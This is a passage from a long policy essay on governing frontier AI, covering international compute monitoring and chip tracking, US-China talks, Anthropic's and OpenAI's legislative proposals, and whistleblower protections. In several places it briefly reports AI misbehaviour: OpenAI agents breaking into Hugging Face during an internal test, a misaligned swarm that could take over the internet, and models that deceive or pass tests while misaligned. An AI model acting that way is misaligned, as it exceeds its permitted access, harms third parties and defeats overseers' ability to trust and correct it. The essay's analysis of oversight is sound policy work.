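None of this shows what a rival is doing with its computers, and the rival's released models lag behind the ones it has internally. Suppose a developer compares its own unreleased model with a rival's latest release and concludes that it is eight months ahead. If the rival has already been using a better model internally for four months, the true lead may be only four months. A developer that had planned five months of safety work would then lose its lead before finishing. Developers with short timelines are especially likely to make this mistake if, as Kokotajlo expects, companies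 hide their best models for longer as they approach AGI.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" among companies. In Karnofsky's scenario, the IAIA has this role worldwide.

### What an international agency would need to see

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI describe in detail what such monitoring might involve. They want much stricter rules than Karnofsky's agency would enforce at first. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The threshold for the ban is low, since OpenAI used about five times as much computing to train gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model it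 released in 2025.

The coalition would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer would need about 12,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, within 100 days.

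New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues would find chips already sold by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Smuggling shows how hard this could be. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the low end of that range is close to the 12,000 chips in the example.

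Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are training new models or running old ones. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first, and later relying on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should keep occasional records of their work, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its training. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips took part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. However, sampling registered chips would not detect a run on smuggled ones.

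Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. If better algorithms keep letting developers do three times as much each year with the same number of operations, then in three years a training run just under the limit will achieve what would take 27 times as much computing today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too. Such research is much harder to monitor, because researchers can devise better algorithms without using more electricity.

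The agency would also have to respond before a breach succeeded. Suppose a secret training run takes 100 days. If inspectors need 40 days to notice it and governments need another 70 to agree on a response, the model will be finished ten days before anyone acts. Governments could save time by agreeing on the steps in advance, such as an inspection within a week and a halt to chip deliveries if the country refuses to allow one.

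Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. A 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND identified six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. Many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested. If transformative AI comes within a year or two, governments will probably have to rely on the crude methods of counting chips and stationing people in data centres.

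### The talks between the United States and China

Diplomacy is at an earlier stage than the research. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the American government also announced a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. None of these reports mentions a limit on training or a right to inspect.

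An incident channel could still be useful without either. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company and, as at Hugging Face, the victim did not know who was responsible, China might take the accident for an attack. A prompt message could prevent retaliation if it reached the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible nuclear missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the operators. The recipient might also doubt the message, because a government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident too.

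### How monitoring could do harm

False alarms could restart the race that an agreement was supposed to stop. If inspectors watch 1,000 data centres, two of which are cheating, a check that catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites will raise about 12 alarms, ten of them false. A government that resumed its own training after any one of these alarms would probably be reacting to an innocent site. Acting only when two independent checks agree would cut the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1 and still catch 1.6 of the two cheats on average. But checks are rarely independent. Whatever makes an honest data centre use an unusual amount of power may also make it look suspicious in satellite photographs.

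Inspections can also become a cover for espionage. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports helped to discredit the inspectors, and the UN replaced their organisation that year. An AI inspector would be an even more tempting recruit for a spy agency, because many algorithmic insights are easy to memorise. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

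Better technology might reduce this risk. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would let evaluators test a model without learning the developer's secrets or revealing their own, such as their test questions. Ideally, an inspector would learn only whether a site had broken the rules.

Such methods would do less to limit the power that monitoring gives to those who control it. Under the MIRI plan, the United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and together they could decide which large AI projects were allowed anywhere in the world. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. A universal limit of 16 chips would also bring many universities and small companies under surveillance, although few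 of them could build anything dangerous soon. A higher limit would spare them but make it easier to hide a large project by splitting it into many small pieces.

The same problem exists on a smaller scale inside companies. A monitor that reads every exchange with an internal model also reads employees' requests for help with safety complaints. A company that wants its staff to report problems would have to keep those records away from the managers whom staff might complain about.

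## Advocating to governments and the public

A developer that monitors its own models and shares its safety findings cannot make a careless rival do the same, but a government can. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 23 per cent. If one developer halves its own risk, that chance falls to about 21 per cent. If a law halves the risk at all five, it falls to about 12 per cent.

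Governments can also provide help that companies can't buy. Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* relays experts' advice that extreme security requires close collaboration with government agencies, which have spent years trying to break into companies and have secret methods of attack. This collaboration has to start long before a company needs the protection. Only governments can make treaties with each other, and they can also make it legal for companies to slow down together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

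### Briefings, warnings, bills and campaigns

In a private briefing, a company can show officials evidence it would never publish, such as the full records of a model's deception. But outsiders can't correct what the company says there, and officials may find it hard to tell whether it is informing them about safety or promoting its products.

A company's public warning reaches voters and legislators, who can pressure every developer at once. It also reaches investors, rivals and foreign governments, and the company can't control which part of the message they remember.

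Supporting a bill commits a company to something more definite, because anyone can read what the bill would require of it. A company sacrifices little by endorsing a bill that will pass anyway, but it may sacrifice a good deal by endorsing one while its competitors are trying to kill it.

Campaign spending changes who holds office rather than what officials believe. The advertisements need not mention AI, so a group can win an election for a candidate who opposes AI rules without persuading any voters that the rules are a bad idea.

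### Whether raising awareness helps

In *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that AI companies generally should not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, though he thought forming relationships with policymakers could be good. He also doubted that raising public awareness was crucial to addressing the risks that worried him most.

Karnofsky's main fear was that people would learn the wrong lesson, that AI is powerful and frightening and so "people like me" should be the ones to build it. That is much easier to grasp than why a model that behaves well in every test may still be misaligned. He expected developers to find fixes for AI misbehaviour that only seemed to work, so people might not learn much even from visible failures. A government that learned only the easy lesson might fund a crash programme of its own, or exempt its national champions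 from safety rules to stay ahead of an adversary.

Warning a government about a dangerous technology can make it determined to build that technology first. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard wanted to prevent a danger, but the letter helped start the American effort that became the Manhattan Project. It was only one cause among several, since the government spent very little on the idea until a British report in 1941 made the bomb look practical. Germany never came close to a bomb, and by the summer of 1945 Szilard was petitioning President Truman not to use the American one on Japan without first offering terms.

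Clymer reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 and put raising awareness of risks at the top of Magma's preparations, ahead of extreme security and of getting ready to use AI for safety research. He scored the options by how much they improve safety for the resources they take, how much they help with other developers' AI, and how much they benefit from starting early, but he held the scores weakly. He thought developers might plausibly create AI within four years that could overpower humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat an eighteenth-century militia. He considered this the most important fact to communicate, and his main reason for putting awareness first was that no AI company seemed to be saying it and explaining what it implied.

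Karnofsky and Clymer are partly talking about different messages. Karnofsky was worried about hype, such as impressive demonstrations that make AI look valuable, while Clymer wants Magma to publish investigations of misalignment, which make AI look untrustworthy. Karnofsky also hoped that understanding of the key risks would grow over time. They still disagree about whether a company can send Clymer's message without also sending the one Karnofsky feared. I think Karnofsky has the stronger case, because any convincing account of how AI could overpower humanity also shows how useful it would be to whoever controlled it.

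That doesn't settle whether to warn the government. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and a warning has a 30 per cent chance of producing rules that lower it to 12 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of starting a crash programme that raises it to 35 per cent. On average, the warning then raises the risk by 0.6 percentage points. If the chance of a crash programme is only 10 per cent, the warning lowers the risk by 0.9 points. Nobody knows the real numbers, but much depends on what the government already believes, because a warning can hardly cause a crash programme that the government would start anyway.

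By late 2026, officials hardly needed a company to tell them that AI was powerful, which had been much less true in 2023. The American government had already cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models and begun talks with China about "super intelligence". This weakened Karnofsky's objection somewhat, since officials were now more likely to be missing the harder lesson about misalignment.

But companies do not always convey the harder lesson alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked the government, in the same documents, for safety rules and for measures to keep chips out of China and preserve America's lead. There is a reasonable safety argument for this, since a lead gives the leader time. But a busy legislator could easily come away with the idea Karnofsky feared.

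### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic asked more of governments during 2026. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policymaking was far too slow for AI. He wanted the government to require testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

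By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI down as well as test it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm would do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

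He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

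Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world, so he thought that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument for preferring a slowdown now to one in 2023. It is less persuasive as a complete defence of his earlier position, because the time gained then could also have been used to write laws and secure data centres.

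On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an early outline for legislation with five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, and further legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

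One way to set the speed limit would be to require a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. If a company would otherwise produce a new generation every 120 days, this wait would slow it by at most about a tenth, since older models can keep working in the meantime. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could slow it by almost a third. The rule would therefore have the most effect when progress was fastest, which is an advantage over a fixed limit. But a law would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", or a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

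### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, is a blueprint for a federal law based on those of California, New York and Illinois. The proposal would add annual outside audits and require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it did not finish in time, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The testing requirement would therefore do little more than briefly delay releases if Congress gave CAISI too little money.

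OpenAI also proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Seven weeks later its own agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test, which such a rule might well not have covered. In September Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that companies promptly notify the victim if a model breaks through another organisation's security during development or evaluation and gains material access to its protected systems.

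The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the June blueprint, points out that OpenAI specified how state laws would be cancelled in much more detail than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the institutions that would do the assessing. Most of those still have to be built, largely by the government. The reason may simply be that these parts are harder to work out. OpenAI itself acknowledged that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would also be a problem for Amodei's speed limit. But if Congress passed only the finished parts, state rules would stop applying to companies before the federal rules could work.

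The second part of the series, in October, was mostly about helping defenders against cyberattacks, though OpenAI also promised concrete proposals for pacing the frontier "soon". On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which was more a statement of principle. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed.

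Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman leave open where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, and what would happen to a developer that did not. These are the questions developers are most likely to disagree on. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, but without a limit and someone to check it, nobody could establish that OpenAI had reached the point where it had to choose.

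| | Anthropic's proposals | OpenAI's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Can the government block a model? | Yes, including its training and internal use | No, according to the June blueprint |
| Who examines the developer? | Embedded evaluators with roughly employee-like access | Annual auditors, and assessors certified by CAISI |
| What would slow progress? | A speed limit on AI that improves AI, and legislation on the industry's overall pace | Shared capability limits, with proof of safeguards at each |
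| What happens to state laws? | Federal law replaces those that cover the same safety functions | Federal law replaces those that cover the same frontier risks |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most over the power to block. Amodei would have officials use it through a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions, which is a sensible precaution after the abrupt shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. The two companies are closer on state laws than their language suggests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" preemption that leaves child safety and consumer protection to the states, but OpenAI would also leave youth protection to them. Either plan could replace California's and New York's frontier safety rules, so the strength of the federal law matters more than how narrowly either company describes the preemption.

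### What the companies have done

The companies' positions on actual bills have been more mixed than their essays. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic at first declined to support it and asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it that September.

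Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the weaker law that followed, about three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI had written to Newsom that August, suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That is true of its position since the law passed, but generous about what it did beforehand. Both companies spoke in favour of New York's RAISE Act around the time it was signed.

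Anthropic and OpenAI have both since moved towards stricter rules. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to give up much of a milder power, but it now wants the government to be able to stop a model before it does any harm. In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessors and one on standards for AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support could only help persuade the governor to sign them.

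OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Complete totals for 2026 will not be available until the companies file their fourth-quarter reports in January. The filings list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but not the positions they took, so readers cannot tell from them whether a company was trying to strengthen a bill or weaken it.

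Campaign money is easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

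OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, support Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Personal and corporate donations are legally distinct, and companies shouldn't control their employees' donations. But Brockman is the company's president and signed the 30 November essay. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill will probably pay more attention to what happened to Bores's campaign than to the blueprint.

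Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's groups had done poorly in the midterm elections and that groups favouring safety rules had done well. It also found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group's results may have depended more on which party's candidates it backed than on the appeal of its views on AI.

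### Are the warnings marketing?

Amodei writes that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself. Some plausible evidence supports the accusation of hype. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. Warning that a product could take over the internet also suggests that it could do a great deal of office work.

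Karnofsky suggested a useful test in 2023. When an AI company says a decision is good for humanity, he asks whether the wish to succeed commercially could justify the same decision. General statements that AI is powerful and risky do badly on this test, because they would help to sell AI even if the speaker did not believe them. A request that the government be able to halt the company's own training runs does better, since few investors would welcome it. So does an act that puts the company at a commercial disadvantage, such as Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model's training from November to January to improve security and alignment.

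Even so, asking for a law is much easier than obeying one. If Amodei thought that Congress would never pass his proposals, he could get credit for them at little risk. Anthropic could answer this suspicion by supporting a strong bill that has a real chance of passing and that its customers and investors dislike.

### Are the companies trying to shut out competitors?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. The proposals do not fit well with the usual version of this charge, which is that expensive rules would crush start-ups. OpenAI's leaders warned in 2023 against applying similar standards to technology far below the level that worried them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Lehane would limit frontier rules to a handful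 of well-resourced laboratories, and Lawfare found that Amodei repeatedly stressed that legislators should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier.

Compliance costs are hardest on companies just large enough for the rules to cover. A cost of $50 million a year would be 5 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $1 billion, but 0.1 per cent for one with $50 billion. Congress could reduce this problem by making the government pay for the testing, or by increasing the duties gradually with a company's size.

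A limit on the industry's pace deserves more suspicion than a testing rule, because it could preserve the companies' ranking at the time it began. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably means that no company would lose ground by being careful, but a company in second place might object that it would not gain any either. Clymer notes that, conversely, officials may see a trailing developer's plea for a slowdown as an attempt to catch up. Both leading and trailing developers can therefore look self-interested when they ask for a limit.

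A rule can be good even if a company backs it out of self-interest. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, publicly backed international limits on them while hoping to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and has worked very well. But scientists outside DuPont had established the danger, and governments wrote the treaty. Karpf's question of who should set the pace of frontier AI development is therefore more useful than guessing at Amodei's motives. Amodei now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

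### Is Anthropic a hypocrite?

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 warning about extinction from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

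The signers disagree about what should happen instead. They include Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years to stop the race to superintelligence, Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI threatens humanity's survival, and people who want AI to advance faster. Their agreement is some evidence that Anthropic's position looks inconsistent to people with differing views, but it does not support any particular policy.

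Amodei set out the company's defence twelve days later, in his second essay. He argues that AI's dangers depend on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful developer can lower the total risk by making careful practice normal, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build it first.

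This answers the crude version of the charge. Someone can consistently believe that a race is dangerous and that leaving it would make it worse, as Karnofsky argued in his 2022 minefield essay. Amodei also admits the main drawback of leading, that a leading company accelerates the whole field as well as having more influence over the others. He believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, but his evidence comes mostly from his own experience of recruiting. It shows that other companies copied some practices, but not that the copying outweighed the acceleration, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

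The organisers' point about February is harder for Anthropic to answer. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A published commitment with a defined trigger would let outsiders check whether Anthropic had kept that promise, but the company has given up the commitments that came closest to this. It offers on-site evaluators and a proposed law instead. Those may be better safeguards, especially if Congress passes the law, but until it does, Anthropic's own leaders decide whether to stop.

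Anthropic's warnings can still be true despite this hypocrisy, and some of the evidence for them comes from outside the company. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face, for example, was OpenAI's, and outsiders examined it. Hypocrisy matters because it affects how people respond to a warning. An official who sees a company racing to build technology it calls dangerous may reasonably conclude that the company does not believe its own warning, or that the risk must be worth taking.

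### Whether warnings change anything

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about it rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following August. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed public warnings during those months, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time. In 2025, after two more years of warnings, the share was still about half. By October 2026 an AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

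In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about them without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. The experiments do not show how long the concern lasts, or whether people would react the same way to a warning from a company with a commercial interest in AI.

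The effect on policy is harder to trace. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked experts for advice, and their report influenced SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's transparency requirements but dropped most of the others. In that case, years of warnings led to a law, but it was considerably milder than those who gave the warnings had wanted.

Things moved faster in the autumn of 2026. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay within days, according to Karpf. By the end of November, Anthropic had embedded evaluators, the United States had arranged an incident hotline with China, and a White House accord had called for industry-wide steps that Amodei considered similar to his own. He may have helped bring this about, but the attack on Hugging Face had already happened in July, and Lehane attributed OpenAI's change of mind to new capabilities rather than to an essay.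 Warnings probably have the most effect just after an event has made them believable, so companies have reason to prepare a detailed proposal before the next such event.

Advocacy remains hardest in Congress. Senate Democrats have promised to make AI a top priority when they take control in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, so they would need enough votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought that Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction. Even popular bills take time. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in early 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei estimates that the swarm he described in September could be possible between March and September 2027.

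## What individual employees can do

Outsiders often learn of a danger at a frontier developer only because someone who works there tells them. An employee who has seen an unreleased model can do anything from raising a worry with a manager to sending documents to a newspaper. Sharing a warning more widely lets more people act on it, but it also puts the employee at greater risk and may reveal more to rivals.

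| Option | What it can achieve | What it may cost the employee | What rivals may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue internally | A quick fix by the people who control the model | Goodwill, and sometimes promotion | Nothing |
| Use a formal reporting channel | A written record, and the attention of directors | Managers may guess who reported | Nothing |
| Tell a regulator | An inquiry with legal force | Legal fees and a strained career, with protection in some cases | Very little, if officials keep the report confidential |
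| Speak publicly under one's own name | Pressure from voters and legislators | Probably the job, and perhaps a lawsuit | Whatever the employee reveals |
| Resign | More freedom to speak, and a costly signal of concern | Salary, unvested shares and influence inside | Little, unless the employee joins a rival |
| Talk anonymously to the press | Public attention without an immediate loss of income | Dismissal if the company identifies the source | Roughly what unreleased models can do |
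| Leak documents | Evidence that outsiders can check | Dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution | Possibly training methods and the design of safeguards |

### Starting inside the company

Employees can sometimes change a company's policy by arguing internally. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, gives an example in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). A draft of the company's Preparedness Framework defined a "Critical" level of risk, at which a model could endanger all of humanity, but did not say whether OpenAI would release such a model. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release models at the two highest risk levels unless it could first reduce the danger, and the company agreed.

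The chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and many or all of those who had spoken up later left. Objecting internally can also harm an employee's position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said he had received an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

Employees can use a formal channel to take a warning past a manager who rejected it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain safety staff report anonymously, to update them monthly on any investigation and to brief directors every quarter. Anonymity offers limited protection, though, because the company can narrow down who reported a test result if only a few people saw it.

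Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI can now also talk to embedded assessors, who can judge technical evidence better than most officials can. Apollo Research cannot publish an OpenAI employee's account without confirmation, so the employee can help most by telling Apollo which records to ask for.

### Going outside

Regulators can demand records that a company would not hand over voluntarily. Since 2016, US trade secret law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover disclosures to reporters.

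A named employee is usually more persuasive than an anonymous one, because readers can check what the person worked on and what they stand to gain. Anonymous sources can still start a debate, as those who spoke to Axios in November did.

Leaked documents are the best evidence, but also the most likely to help a rival. Leaking also carries a risk that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 employees see a document that would do more harm than good if published, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the public needs it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 64 per cent. In effect, the most alarmed employee decides for everyone. Anyone considering a leak should therefore first find out what colleagues who have seen the same evidence think, and take it seriously if most of them disagree.

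Employees can often warn the public without revealing many company secrets if they describe what a model did but don't publish the test report, which may show how the company trains and monitors the model.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees who had earned equity 60 days to sign an agreement that barred them from disparaging the company for life. If they refused, they could lose vested shares, which they had already fully earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, so current employees had little chance of hearing about the terms before resigning.

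Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement when he left in 2024, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them. AI News reported that Altman said he was embarrassed but that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but the threat of losing equity could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out.

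Altman also said he hadn't known about the terms. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune (2025)). The declaration supported a brief by 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov worked for a competitor by then, but lying in a court declaration is riskier than lying to a reporter.

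Saunders had planned to leave quietly, and says the agreement destroyed his remaining trust in the company. He noticed that it could also have undermined OpenAI's safety procedures, because the company could have fired a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then used the person's equity to keep them from telling the public or the government about the dispute.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.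 About half of the signatories were anonymous, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers called the company reckless but offered few details. The complaint is fair, although the letter was about confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo did give one example, saying that in 2022 Microsoft had begun testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he was told Microsoft had not first got approval from the two companies' joint safety board. His account, published in the NZ Herald, gave the public a specific claim to check and revealed almost nothing to rivals about how to build GPT-4.

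One signer, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI for dropping the exit agreements but warned that employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Dropping the agreements protected vested shares, but people who lose their jobs still usually lose their unvested shares. An engineer whose $4 million grant vests evenly over four years would lose $3 million if fired after the first year.

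### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law. This leaves a large gap, because no general law forbids a company from training a model that its own staff consider dangerous. Sayidali and colleagues point out that an employee who had warned the government that OpenAI's agents might break into another company would have had uncertain protection, even if the warning proved accurate.

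SB 53 fills part of this gap in California. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the threshold for such a risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, is too high. However, SB 53 also protects the same employees when they report a violation of the law itself. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework may be violating SB 53, so an employee who reports the breach may be protected without having to show a catastrophic risk.

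California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the training computers and happens to find a problem may have no protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists or outside assessors such as METR.

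If an employee who does qualify shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. New York's general whistleblower law covers more people. It protects workers in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

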